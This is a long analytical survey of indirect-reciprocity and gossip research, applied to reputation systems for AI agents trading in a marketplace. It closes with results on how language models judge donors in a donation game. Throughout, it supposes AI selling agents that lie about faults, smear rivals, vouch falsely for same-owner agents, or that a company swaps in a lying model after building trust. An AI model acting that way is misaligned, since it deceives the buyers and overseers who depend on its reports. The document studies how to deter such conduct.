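In *Tit for Tattling*, Odouard and Price (2022) asked whether indirect reciprocity could itself keep reports truthful. In their first model, agents meet in random pairs each round and decide whether to help each other. Each agent then tags its partner 1 or 0. This tag replaces any earlier one and is visible to the partner's next partner. Nearly all agents help partners tagged 1, refuse partners tagged 0, and choose tags by stern judging.

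This population cooperates but isn't stable, for two reasons. First, an agent's payoff doesn't depend on the tags it gives others, so an agent that tags everyone 1 earns as much as one that tags accurately. Second, once everyone has a 1, no agent meets a 0, so agents that would help anybody can become common by chance and allow defectors to spread.

The second model adds observers and mistakes. In each round, an agent is an observer with probability p and otherwise deals with a partner as before. An observer watches one other agent, which may itself be an observer, and sees what happened and what tag that agent gave. The observer gives the watched agent a 1 if it would have given the same tag and a 0 if not. Odouard and Price call this meta-signalling. An agent also gets a 0 if it fails to report when it should, so it has a reason to report a liar even if the liar might retaliate.

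Mistakes solve the other problem. Agents occasionally refuse a good partner or give the wrong tag by accident, so there are always some agents tagged 0. An agent that helps anybody will eventually help one of them and get a 0 for it. An agent that tags everyone 1 will also get a 0 if an observer sees it give that tag to someone who misbehaved.

### What a false report costs

With c and b as in the donation game, Odouard and Price's formula for the expected cost of a false report is

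p × [(1 − p)k / (1 − p(1 − p)k)] × (1 − 2e′) × b

The last term, (1 − 2e′) × b, is what an agent loses in its next deal by having the tag 0 instead of 1. The probability e′ is the chance that exactly one of two agents makes a mistake, either the one that gives the tag or the partner that acts on it. If both make a mistake, the mistakes cancel out. The symbol k is the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later.

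The fraction in brackets accounts for the wait until that deal. In the next round, the agent deals with a partner with probability 1 − p and suffers the loss. With probability p it observes instead and keeps its 0 for another round, unless another agent observes it, in which case a new tag replaces the old one. The p at the front is the probability that an observer checked the report.

Suppose that b is 3, c is 1, p is 0.1, k is 0.95, and agents make mistakes in 2 percent of their acts and 2 percent of their tags. Then e′ is 0.0392, and a 0 lowers an agent's payoff in its next deal by 2.76. The fraction is about 0.935, which reduces the loss to 2.58. An observer checks only one report in ten, so a false report lowers its author's expected payoff by about 0.26.

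Refusing a good partner, or lying to one about a failing disk, is much riskier. The agent's tag then depends on its conduct in the deal unless an observer replaces the tag, so the agent loses 0.9 × 2.58 = 2.33 on average. Lying saves it 1 unit, which leaves it about 1.33 worse off.

With these payoffs, honest dealing is stable if e′ is below about 0.30, k is above about 0.43 and p is below about 0.46. Reports stay truthful if p is above zero and e′ is below one half, because a reporter in this model gains nothing from lying, so even a tiny expected loss is enough to deter it.

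The model also deals with the regress without a final judge whom everyone trusts, as long as enough agents at each level follow the norm. When p is 0.1, most reports have no observer, and very few observers have an observer of their own. But no agent knows whether anyone is watching it, so an observer loses the same 0.26 for a false verdict as a reporter loses for a false report.

### Reporters with something to gain

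Odouard and Price argue that agents gain nothing by smearing or falsely praising others, because each agent's payoff depends on its own reputation. This is reasonable in their model, where the population is infinite and partners meet at random. In a marketplace, though, sellers compete for the same buyers. A reporter would send a false report if it expected to gain more than 0.26 by doing so. If discrediting a rival would win a seller's agent a sale worth 1, the agent would smear the rival whenever the chance of success was better than about one in four.

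Checking more reports raises the penalty for a false report but lowers the penalty for lying to a good partner. If p is 0.25, the penalty for a false report is 0.60, but the penalty for lying to a good partner falls from 1.33 to 0.80. This happens because each agent has only one tag, so a verdict on its report erases the verdict on its last deal. When p reaches about 0.46, lying to good partners becomes worthwhile, and the penalty for a false report is still only about 0.85. So with these payoffs, no amount of checking can deter a false report that gains its author 1 unit, which is what the seller gains by hiding the disk.

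A marketplace could avoid this conflict by storing separate verdicts on each agent's deals and reports, and letting agents sanction anyone with a bad mark in either. Checking 40 percent of reports would then give the sender of a false report an expected loss of about 1.05.

Checking also takes effort, which the model leaves out. Since 98 percent of tags are correct, an observer could approve every report without looking and be wrong only 2 percent of the time, losing about 0.005 per report in the example. If the effort of reading the message log outweighs that loss, the observer does better not to read it, and the reporters have no real supervision. Számadó and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Suzuki and Kimura in which a reputation system could not evolve if building reputations reduced payoffs even very slightly. A marketplace could respond by occasionally planting false reports and marking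 down the observers that approve them.

The proof also assumes that nearly everyone already follows the norm. If a fifth of observers reversed their verdicts, a false report would leave the reporter about 0.16 worse off instead of 0.26, and if half did, the reporter would be no worse off. If more than half did, observers would on balance reward false reports and punish true ones. Odouard and Price leave open how likely a population is to reach the truthful state from a mixed start. They suggest that competition between groups could favour it, since groups that reach the state would remain in it without help. A platform operator could more easily supply honest observers itself until enough agents follow the norm.

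### Norms that reward what they prescribe

Third, Odouard and Price's result relies on what they call an aligned norm, one that rewards the conduct it prescribes. Stern judging is aligned because agents are supposed to help good partners and refuse bad ones, and they earn a good record for doing either. Image scoring, used with the same action rule, isn't aligned, because it lowers agents' scores for refusing bad partners.

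For punishers, alignment means that if a marketplace wants its agents to sanction known liars, agents who do so should keep their good records. Alignment doesn't determine which sanction to prescribe. A marketplace could tell its agents to refuse to deal with known liars and still count every false statement as a lie, including one told to a known liar. That norm would also be aligned, because an agent that lied back would be marked down for something the norm didn't prescribe.

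However, it isn't enough for a norm to reward what it prescribes. If a norm told agents to be truthful to everyone and gave them credit for it, nothing would happen to an agent with a bad record unless the norm also prescribed some other sanction.

The second model applies the same principle to reports. An observer approves a report if it would have made the same one, regardless of the subject or the reporter's opinion of the subject. An agent that truthfully reports a lie therefore keeps its good record, while one that invents a lie to punish a known liar loses its good record if an observer notices. Stern judging thus allows sellers to deceive a known liar about a disk, but not to make false reports about that liar.

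Tags contain verdicts rather than facts, and Odouard and Price see a danger that a reporter with a different idea of good conduct will put that idea into everybody else's information. A marketplace could limit this by asking reporters only for facts, such as what the seller's agent wrote and what the technician found, and applying the norm itself. Reporters could still lie, but observers would have specific claims to check.

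### How people lie in gossip

People lie about others even when they report only numbers. In *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca (2020) divided 320 people into groups of 16, half investors and half trustees. In each of 20 rounds, an investor with 10 tokens decided how many to send to a trustee. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee decided how many to return. The investor then told the trustee's next investor how many tokens had gone each way. The message could be false, and the trustee never saw it.

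In half of the groups, investors also competed as a red and a blue team, and each member of the team that earned more received a bonus of 5 Australian dollars. In the control groups, investors had colours too, but everyone received a bonus of 2.50 dollars.

| Share of messages that were false | To own colour | To other colour |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 21% | 19% |
| Competition | 20% | 43% |

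Competition between the gossiper and the audience doubled the rate of lying, but only to rivals. If each of those lies had reversed a verdict, q would have been 1 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.14 for messages between rivals, below the one third that the server sale requires. Investors partly allowed for the lying. In the control groups, the next investor transferred 5.17 more tokens when told that a trustee had returned half of its tokens rather than none. Under competition, the next investor transferred 3.39 more tokens if the message came from a teammate and 1.71 more if it came from a rival.

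Surprisingly, trust held up under competition. Trustees returned 34 percent of their tokens, compared with 37 percent without competition, a difference that was not statistically significant, and investors sent about as much in both conditions. Peters and Fonseca conclude that trustees didn't notice how much less their conduct now affected their reputation. That is to be expected, since the experimenters had told trustees nothing about the investors' competition. AI agents that copy whatever earns most, or whose developers can inspect the marketplace's rules, might adjust much faster.

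Many of the lies were also less harmful than they sound. Peters and Fonseca distinguish misrepresentation, which means reporting a good trustee as bad or the reverse, from exaggeration, which means overstating how good or bad the trustee was. Investors who explained their misrepresentations said they wanted to harm the audience. Those who exaggerated mostly wanted to help the audience or to reward or punish the trustee. One investor described telling teammates that a trustee had returned none of the tokens it received, when it had returned 3, to make sure they wouldn't send it any.

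Exaggerated messages hurt untrustworthy trustees more than true messages did, while trustworthy trustees earned about the same either way. In the control groups, later investors matched their trust to a trustee's past conduct more closely after an exaggerated message than after a true one. If a record can only be good or bad, exaggeration doesn't change it. Exaggeration would matter in a marketplace that scaled the penalty to the size of the lie, because reporters could increase the penalty by overstating the harm.

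An earlier experiment by the same researchers, Fonseca and Peters (2017), also found that people lied largely to punish untrustworthy players, and that these lies didn't reduce trust. Trust fell when the experimenters made the gossip highly inaccurate by delivering messages about the wrong person, but it was still higher than when players couldn't communicate at all. Inaccurate reports may therefore be better than none, at least among people who are already somewhat inclined to cooperate.

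Results like these are fairly rare. According to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, most experiments on gossip either study only the threat of it or give participants no reason to lie, so their finding that gossip promotes cooperation is weak evidence that it would do so among competitors in a marketplace.

Meta-signalling also requires somebody to act on a false report after detecting it. Fonseca and Peters (2021) tested this with two more trust-game studies in *People are adept at detecting gossipers' lies but may not reward honesty*. As the title indicates, detecting the lies was easier than acting on them. Fonseca and Peters also found little earlier evidence that people are willing to punish dishonest gossipers. Observers in Odouard and Price's model do so because they otherwise risk a 0, a risk people seldom face in ordinary conversation. Developers could instruct AI agents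 to check and mark reports, but a self-interested agent would still need a reason to follow the instruction.

### Covering up for allies

A reporter may share an interest with the agent it reports on. Dores Cruz, van der Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Nasty and Noble Notes*, studied this situation in an online scenario with 350 people and a laboratory experiment with 126. Both used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. A third person, the gossiper, saw whether the first player cooperated and could send the second player a true or false report before that player chose. The gossiper earned the same as the first player in one condition and the same as the second in another. The laboratory experiment added a condition in which the gossiper's earnings depended on neither player's.

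Gossipers who shared the first player's earnings lied more often than those with independent earnings, mainly by claiming that a defector had cooperated. This was in their interest because a second player who believed the claim would probably cooperate and lose out. Gossipers who shared the second player's earnings could have gained by claiming that a cooperator had defected, so that the second player would defect, but they didn't tell this lie more often than independent gossipers. People seem to have been more willing to cover for a partner who had defected than to accuse a stranger who had cooperated, though Peters and Fonseca's investors were quite willing to slander honest trustees when it hurt a rival.

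Cover-ups may also do more damage than false accusations. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated 200 agents in groups that played a public goods game, where members can pay into a common pot that the whole group shares. The fixed half of each group chose the other members based on experience and gossip, but listeners sometimes misunderstood the gossip. When they mistook good agents for bad ones, cooperators still won in groups of 20, and in groups of four cooperation survived until almost half of such messages went wrong. Mistaking bad agents for good ones did more harm, because defectors then got into several groups at once. Errors in both directions did the most harm.

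These errors were random, whereas a strategic liar would choose its targets. The asymmetry still matters in a marketplace where buyers can choose among many sellers, because losing one honest seller to a false accusation does buyers little harm, while each accepted liar can cheat many of them. Giardini and Vilone suggest reversing the Latin maxim that doubt should favour the accused. Under such a rule, however, a falsely accused honest seller may lose most of its trade, and a rival could exploit the rule by raising doubts.

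A company that runs many agents on one marketplace is like the gossiper who shares the first player's earnings. If its buying agents can vouch for its selling agents, each false recommendation may bring the company far more than the 0.26 it risks. The marketplace would need to know which agents have the same owner and disregard their reports about each other. Excluding known liars from reporting may be a mistake, though. In Giardini and Vilone's simulations, cooperation held up less well when only agents that had good opinions of each other could gossip, because defectors also had useful information about other defectors. But their defectors never lied in gossip, so the result applies only to known liars whose reports somebody checks.

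Reporters can also avoid responsibility by attributing a claim to someone else. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes a study in several languages in which people were more likely to present information as second-hand when it was false, and more so when the characters in the story were competing for something scarce. If a reporter writes only that "people say" something, observers can't tell whose reputation to lower. An agent could likewise pass on a rumour about a rival without naming its source. To give reporters something at stake, the marketplace would have to accept only reports from identified agents about deals they took part in or observed, and treat an agent that repeats a rumour as its author.

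## When judges disagree or the record is blank

Most of the results so far depend on a public record that gives every agent the same view of who has lied. AI agents that rely on their own memory of past dealings, or on what they have heard from others, will often disagree about this. An agent that sanctions a liar then can't be sure that observers also consider the target a liar, and they may take the sanction for an offence.

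### How one disagreement leads to others

Suppose every agent uses stern judging. A has misread a message log and wrongly believes that C lied about a disk, while B thinks well of C. C asks A about a network switch, and A keeps quiet about a fault, which everyone sees. A considers its refusal justified, but B saw A refuse an honest agent and marks A as bad. When A later needs information from B, B refuses. A still thinks well of itself, so it marks B as bad. A and B now consider each other bad, although both followed the same norm and the only mistake was one misread log.

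The disagreement also damages the reputations of agents that had no part in it. If a fourth agent, D, tells C the truth about a server, B approves, but A thinks D has helped a liar and marks D as bad. The table compares this case under three norms, starting from a population in which A's opinion of C is the only bad one.

| Event | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
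| A refuses C | B marks A as bad | B marks A as bad | B marks A as bad |
| D tells C the truth | A and B both approve of D | A and B both approve of D | B approves of D, A marks D as bad |
| C tells D the truth | A thinks well of C again | A thinks well of C again | A thinks well of C again, unless it has marked D as bad |

A loses B's good opinion under all three norms. But under image scoring and simple standing, telling the truth is always judged good, so A and B agree about D whatever they think of C. Under image scoring they also agree about refusals, because judging a refusal doesn't require an opinion of C. The disadvantage of image scoring is that any agent that refuses A also gets a bad reputation.

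Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, calculated what happens after one player wrongly judges another to be bad, if everyone sees every act and nobody makes another mistake. In a population of 50 under stern judging, their formulas give each turn a 1 in 50 chance of correcting that opinion and an equal chance of creating another bad one. Under simple standing, a correction is 49 times as likely as a new bad opinion.

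A stern-judging population of 50 returns to full agreement 98 percent of the time, after an average of 175 turns. In the other 2 percent of cases, one agent and the rest of the population end up thinking badly of each other, and no later act can change this. Under simple standing, the population always recovers, in about 50 turns.

### Stern judging with private opinions

The 2013 paper *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, by Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki, shows that repeated mistakes can destroy agreement about reputations. They simulated 100 agents that all started with good reputations. On average, 99 percent of agents saw each act, and each observer had a 1 percent chance of assigning the wrong reputation. After 50 turns the agents still mostly agreed. After 5,000 turns, or about 50 per agent as donor, their opinions had no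 visible pattern, and in the long run half were good and half bad.

They also proved that the share of good opinions is exactly one half whenever some agents miss some acts or make any assessment errors, compared with about 95 percent in the earlier public-record example. Even very small errors therefore remove almost all the benefit of stern judging. Uchida and Sasaki explain this by saying that a disagreement between two observers is never resolved. Calculations by Hilbe and colleagues show that this is too strong, since single disagreements usually are resolved, but more slowly than new ones appear.

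Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, tracked how many agents think well of each agent. Their formulas show why agreement fades under stern judging. Suppose 90 percent of agents think well of C and each observer misjudges 10 percent of the time. If D helps C, 82 percent of agents will think well of D. If another agent then helps D, 76 percent will think well of that agent, and the next helper in the chain gets 70 percent. The figure keeps falling towards 50. Under simple standing, the figure is 90 percent at every step because observers approve of help whoever receives it.

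Once opinions are random, stern judging gives agents no reason to be honest. Whatever the seller's agent says about the disk, each observer is as likely to approve as to disapprove. The agent still gains 1 unit by hiding the fault, and doing so no longer damages its reputation.

### The leading eight without a shared record

Hilbe and colleagues simulated all of the leading eight norms in a population of 50, with a benefit five times the cost. Each norm competed against unconditional helpers and permanent defectors, and agents tended to copy those that earned more. Each bystander saw an act with probability 0.9, and each agent that learned of an act misread it 5 percent of the time. This produced more than two misreadings per turn, too many for a population that needs 175 turns to recover from one.

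| Norm | Recovery from one disagreement | Share of time the norm prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (Sugden's standing) | certain, fast | 30.0% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | certain, slow | 89.1% |
| L3 (simple standing) | certain, fast | 0.5% |
| L4 | almost certain, fast | 0.1% |
| L5 | certain, slow | 0.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | 98%, slow | 0.0% |
| L7 (staying) | almost certain, fast | 24.4% |
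| L8 (judging) | 98%, slow | 50.0%, without cooperation |

Fast recovery isn't enough, since simple standing recovers quickly and still almost never prevailed. Its weakness, described earlier, is that a known liar can restore its reputation by lying to another known liar. When a third of the population were permanent defectors, agents using simple standing thought well of 31 percent of them, and agents using stern judging thought well of 50 percent. Once defectors had taken over, agents using either norm had almost no chance of displacing them.

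Only consistent standing did well against both rivals. It is like stern judging, except that two known liars can't clear their names by lying to each other. But even when consistent standing was common, cooperation rarely exceeded 65 percent. It also has the same drawback as stern judging, which is that it penalises a good agent for telling a known liar the truth.

### When simple standing is stable

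Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, are more optimistic about simple standing. They compared all 16 second-order norms in a very large population where everyone observes every act but makes their own errors in assessing it. Only three norms resisted every rival. One was to consider everybody bad, another was shunning, under which hardly anybody helps, and the third was simple standing, under which cooperation is nearly complete. Stern judging and image scoring were never stable. Under simple standing, if 2 percent of assessments are wrong, about 98 percent of agents think well of a typical honest agent and only about 4 percent think well of a typical permanent liar.

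Fujimoto and Ohtsuki say their results contradict those of Hilbe and colleagues because they asked a different question. They tested whether a few newcomers with another norm can spread in a population that already uses simple standing, while Hilbe and colleagues also let chance carry a population from one norm to another. Simple standing may therefore keep a marketplace honest if it starts out honest, but it is bad at restoring honesty where lying has become common.

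Simple standing is also stable only for some ratios of b to c. With 10 percent of assessments wrong, it was stable when b was 3 times c, as in the server sale, but not at 1.1 or 20 times. Image scorers spread if b is too low, and agents that trust everyone spread if it is too high.

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, put the upper limit much lower, at about 2 when errors are rare. This is because about half of the bad opinions an agent then holds are its own mistakes, and the other half concern agents that nearly everyone thinks badly of. So if the seller's agent thinks a buyer is a liar, a random observer will disagree about half of the time. Lying to that buyer saves 1 unit but loses, on average, half of a good reputation worth 3, or 1.5 units, so the seller would do better by 0.5 to tell the truth.

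The two limits probably differ because the two models include different rivals. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, even an agent that means to trust everyone sometimes misjudges a partner and refuses it, which damages its own reputation. In Murase and Hilbe's model, unconditional helpers never refuse anyone. Under that assumption, unconditional truth-tellers would slowly replace the agents that sanction in the server market, and liars could then spread. Murase and Hilbe cite earlier findings that simple standing and unconditional helping can coexist stably when the only other rivals are defectors, but nobody knows whether such a mixture would survive against a wider range of rivals.

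Their most general theorem is that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when agents' opinions are completely independent, as when only one agent sees each act and nobody talks about it. The seller can't infer what the observer thinks of a buyer from its own opinion, so it gains nothing by treating buyers differently. If reputation is worth enough, the seller does best to tell everyone the truth, and otherwise to lie to everyone.

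### Sharing opinions

A shared record removes disagreement entirely, and under stern judging it doesn't have to be complete to work. Let a be the probability that a second agent also thinks well of someone the first agent thinks well of, and let m be the share of wrong assessments. From Murase and Hilbe's conditions, honesty towards good partners is worthwhile under stern judging when

(1 − 2m)(2a − 1) > c/b

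This is the earlier threshold, q > c/b, multiplied by a factor for agreement. With b = 3, c = 1 and m = 0.02, a must exceed about 0.67. If all agents watch every act and form their own opinions, a is 0.5, and stern judging fails for any payoffs.

Gossip can close that gap. Murase and Hilbe analyse a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which each agent observes one act by each of the others, and then randomly chosen agents pass on their opinions until the next round of observation. With the server's payoffs and 2 percent of assessments wrong, stern judging becomes stable in a population of 50 once each agent hears about five opinions of every other agent per round. The required number rises in proportion to the population, so it would be about 100 for 1,000 agents. At this minimum, only about 60 percent of opinions are good. The model also assumes that agents pass on their opinions truthfully.

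Murase and Hilbe connect their result to work by Dalkiran and colleagues, which suggests that a group can punish an offence only if its members have common knowledge of it. An agent that has caught a liar would therefore do better to report the lie, with the evidence, and wait for a shared verdict before punishing. If it immediately refuses to cooperate with the liar, it risks its own reputation and the other agents learn nothing about the liar.

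### Taking the other agent's perspective

Observers can also avoid the quarrel by judging an act according to what the actor believed. In the example, B would consider the refusal justified because A thought C was a liar, and B would keep its good opinion of A. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki list this kind of empathy among the mechanisms that have helped cooperation in earlier models with private opinions.

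A cheat can easily abuse this excuse by claiming it believed its victim was a liar. AI agents could be easier to check than people, because a marketplace could require an agent to log its reason for distrusting a partner before acting. That would stop the agent from inventing a reason afterwards, but not from logging a false one in advance.

The actor can make the same effort instead. A could ask other agents about C before refusing it, find that they think well of C, and tell C the truth. Marcus Krellner and The Anh Han have studied a similar strategy, which they call pleasing. It prevents most quarrels that start from one agent's mistake. But if C did lie and only A knows, following the majority will leave the lie unpunished. This is another reason for A to report what it saw.

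### Graded scores

A single misreading does less harm if an observer keeps a running score instead of a good-or-bad verdict. Suppose scores run from 0 to 3, telling the truth adds 1, lying subtracts 1, and an agent counts as good at 2 or 3. An observer that misreads 5 percent of acts will judge an always-honest agent bad about 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if only the last act counts. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, conclude that scores like these can make cooperation stable where binary verdicts fail.

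The drawback, as with Nowak and Sigmund's image scores, is that a high score also protects a liar. If nobody misreads its acts, an agent with a score of 3 can lie in every second deal and still count as good. A marketplace could subtract more for a lie, but then one misreading could again ruin an honest agent's score. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* describes a similar trade-off for reputations on a continuous scale. If reputations respond only weakly to what agents do, cooperation needs a larger benefit relative to its cost to remain stable.

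### Forgiving at random

Observers can also forgive some lies at random. Murase and Hilbe discuss Generous Scoring, a version of image scoring in which observers always approve of help and forgive refusals just often enough that an agent neither gains nor loses by refusing. With the server's payoffs, observers would forgive two lies in three. A liar would then lose its good reputation one time in three, for an average loss of 1 unit, which equals what it gained by lying.

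As under ordinary image scoring, observers don't have to agree about the listener. Honest agents also recover quickly from mistakes. If 2 percent of verdicts are wrong, about 97 percent of opinions are still good, far more than under stern judging or ordinary image scoring with private opinions.

But this balance gives honesty no advantage. Ignoring mistakes, an honest agent earns 3 − 1 = 2 from one turn in each role, and an agent that lies to everyone earns two thirds of 3, which is also 2. Liars can therefore become common by chance, so Murase and Hilbe don't count the norm as evolutionarily stable. Deals of different sizes are also a problem, because a lie that gained 1.5 units would still lose the agent only 1 on average.

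Random forgiveness can increase disagreement under a norm that considers the listener's reputation. If two observers agree that A deserves a bad verdict, but each independently forgives it with a probability of one third, they will disagree about A four times in nine. Under stern judging, each of those disagreements can lead to others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes forgiveness from generosity in acting, where an agent sometimes helps a partner it considers bad. Such help doesn't add random verdicts, and under simple standing observers would approve of it whatever they thought of the partner.

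### Agents without a record

Some agents have no known reputation. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that this is a problem for observers as well as for partners. Under stern judging, if B doesn't know whether C is a liar, it can't tell whether A was right to refuse C. Most models have agents treat a partner's unknown reputation as good, as in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026).

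The starting reputation makes little difference for agents that stay in the population. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) proved in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* that, under five common norms, reputations settle at the same level wherever they start, as long as agents don't change their strategies in the meantime. This holds for both public and private assessment. Hilbe and colleagues also got the same results when they assigned the first reputations at random.

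Staying, which leaves an agent's reputation unchanged after it deals with a bad partner, is an exception. When Hilbe and colleagues started everyone with a bad reputation under this norm, no agent could earn a good one. Morsky and colleagues show that this state is unstable, so a few agents with good reputations would be enough to end it. A marketplace that used staying and distrusted newcomers would need some trusted agents at the start.

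### Dropping a bad name

The starting reputation matters much more if agents can return under a new name. If a known liar can freely open a new account and other agents treat newcomers as good, the liar keeps the 1 unit it gained by lying, avoids the usual loss of 2.7 and can lie in every deal. No norm in this theory can prevent that, however accurate the record is.

Economists call this the problem of cheap pseudonyms. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed it in 2001 for a large population of players who meet at random, sometimes make mistakes and can change their names. They found that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they build a reputation. They also proved that no other arrangement in their model can do much better, so some mistreatment of honest newcomers is unavoidable as long as players can change names freely.

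Given the server's numbers, starting again with a blank record is unattractive if a newcomer loses more than 1 unit compared with an agent in good standing. If agents check records nine times in ten, they must refuse at least 37 percent of the newcomers they recognise to make the loss that large. Each honest newcomer then loses 1 unit too, while the agents that refuse it save only about a third of a unit in total, so the market loses about 0.67 units per newcomer.

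An entry fee of 1 unit would deter the liar equally well without wasting anything, since somebody receives the money, and the fee can be raised to deter bigger lies. Even refusing every newcomer wouldn't deter a lie that gains 5 units, but a deposit of more than 5 would, particularly if the marketplace held it until buyers had had time to discover hidden faults. Friedman and Resnick object that fees keep out honest participants who expect to gain little.

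Dues and fees are a small burden on an agent that makes thousands of deals. But people may start an AI agent for a single purchase and delete it afterwards. If each of these agents had to build its own reputation, it would pay dues on its only deal, and a bad reputation couldn't hurt it afterwards. The reputation therefore has to belong to something that lasts longer, such as the person or company the agent works for.

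Friedman and Resnick suggested giving each participant one free name that it can't replace, using encryption to keep the person behind it anonymous. For AI agents, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed "identity binding" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which would tie an agent's actions to a legal identity. A company would then keep its bad record however many agents it created. Identity binding would also help a marketplace notice when agents that vouch for each other have the same owner. An owner could get around it by registering a new company, but that takes more time and money than opening an account.

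A lasting name solves only part of the problem, because the agent behind it can change. If a company replaces the language model that runs its selling agent, the record still shows how the old model behaved, and the new one may be more or less honest. A company could exploit this by building up buyers' trust with a careful model and then switching to one that lies. Treating every update as a new agent would be too strict, since companies update their agents often and would have to start over as newcomers each time. A marketplace could keep one record per company, show when the company last changed its model, and ask for a larger deposit until the new model had made some deals.

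## Which norms language models apply as judges

Instead of choosing a norm, a marketplace for AI agents may have a language model read the message log and judge whether the seller's agent behaved well. The model's norm then comes from its training and its instructions. Researchers have started to measure these norms, but they have mostly asked models about people who withhold help, not about liars.

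### The donation game as a questionnaire

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) described a donation game to 21 models and required each to call the donor "good" or "bad". Each prompt gave the names of the donor and recipient, the model's previous opinion of the recipient (good or bad), and whether the donor had helped.

The researchers combined five wordings, 16 names from four world regions and nine situations, such as a request for money to buy food, into 43,200 prompts. That is 10,800 for each of the four cases that the theory's norms judge. A model's norm is therefore a set of four percentages, one for each case, and can fall anywhere between the textbook norms.

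Nearly all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing to. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, which approved of 85 percent of donors who refused a good person. The models disagreed more about bad recipients. Fourteen of them almost always approved of helping a bad person, as image scoring and simple standing both require, but they approved of between 3 and 73 percent of refusals, where image scoring would approve of none and simple standing would approve of all.

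The table gives some examples. The last column shows what an agent would gain by refusing a bad partner if the model's verdicts were the public record, using the formula 1 + 2.7 × (L − T) from the section on standing and stern judging.

| Model | Approves of helping a bad partner | Approves of refusing a bad partner | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 3% | −1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 14% | −1.22 |
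| Gemma 2 27B | 46% | 1% | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 62% | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 69% | 0.16 |
| Grok 2 | 72% | 51% | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84% | 68% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 70% | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 83% | 2.51 |

Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell between image scoring and shunning, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no clear rule.

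With the server's payoffs, refusing to help a bad agent saves 1 unit, so an agent can gain by refusing even if the judge approves of refusing somewhat less often than of helping. The gap has to stay below 37 percentage points. It was larger for 14 of the 21 models, though only just for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so an agent judged by any of them would lose by sanctioning. Of the other seven, Llama 2 7B approved of so many refusals that an agent would also gain by cheating good partners. The verdicts of the remaining six would support both honesty towards good agents and sanctions on bad ones.

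This is harder when a reputation is more valuable. If the benefit is five times the cost and everyone reads the record, the gap has to stay below 20 points, and only DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B meet that limit.

These calculations assume that a model would judge a lie told to a known liar as it judges a refusal to help a bad person. It might well judge the lie more harshly, in which case even fewer models would support punishing liars by lying to them.

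### What those verdicts do to a population

Pires and colleagues put the measured norms into a simulation of 100 agents. Each agent always helped, never helped or helped only partners it considered good, and agents tended to copy others that earned more. The benefit of help was five times its cost. Intended help failed 1 percent of the time, and 1 percent of assessments were wrong. They assumed that all agents consulted the same model and adopted its judgment. They measured cooperation as the long-run probability that a donor helps.

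With public records, the index was about 0.96 for norms near stern judging, 0.75 near simple standing, 0.51 near image scoring and 0.24 near shunning. Most models fell between 0.5 and 0.75, and only Llama 3.3 70B's norm brought cooperation near its maximum. GPT-4o did worse than its approval of refusals to help bad people would suggest, because it also approved of a fifth of refusals to help good people.

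The order reversed when agents kept private opinions. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B fell almost to zero, as expected from the earlier results on stern judging. Cooperation under Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose norm is close to image scoring, stayed moderate with or without a shared record.

Simple standing also did badly with private opinions, which fits Murase and Hilbe's finding that it becomes unstable when the benefit is this large relative to the cost.

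Agents can disagree even if they all use the same model as judge. Pires and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely answer each time, so the differences between a model's verdicts on the same case came from the wording, names and situations. GPT-4o approved of 69 percent of refusals to bad people. If two agents described the same refusal to it in unrelated ways, they would get different verdicts about 43 percent of the time. Agents working from the same message log would disagree less, but a marketplace could avoid the problem by asking the model once and publishing its verdict.

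### How names, settings and instructions change the verdict

The models' verdicts also varied with gender and with the region a name suggested, by up to almost 10 percent. On average, the models were more lenient when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman. The description of the request had a larger effect. When the prompt described a concrete need and stated the cost to the donor and the benefit to the recipient, the models were almost 40 percent less likely to approve of refusing a bad person than when the request was vague.

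An AI marketplace could replace agents' names with random identifiers. Removing details of the situation would be harder, because the judge has to consider the size of the loss. A seller's agent that refused to deal with a known liar might get a worse verdict just because the log showed how badly the liar needed the server.

Some models also declined to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often replied that it couldn't call someone good or bad on so little information, and Phi-4 listed considerations instead. They did this more often when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues left these answers out of the averages, so the percentages for these models cover only the cases they judged. If a marketplace left an agent's record unchanged whenever its judge declined, an agent with a good record would sometimes keep it after refusing to help an honest partner.

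The researchers then retested four models with one of four instructions added to the prompt. The instructions were to imagine everyone judging the same way, to consider what the model would have done as the donor, to check that the verdict rewards cooperation, or to remember that verdicts influence others and that the goal is to maximise cooperation.

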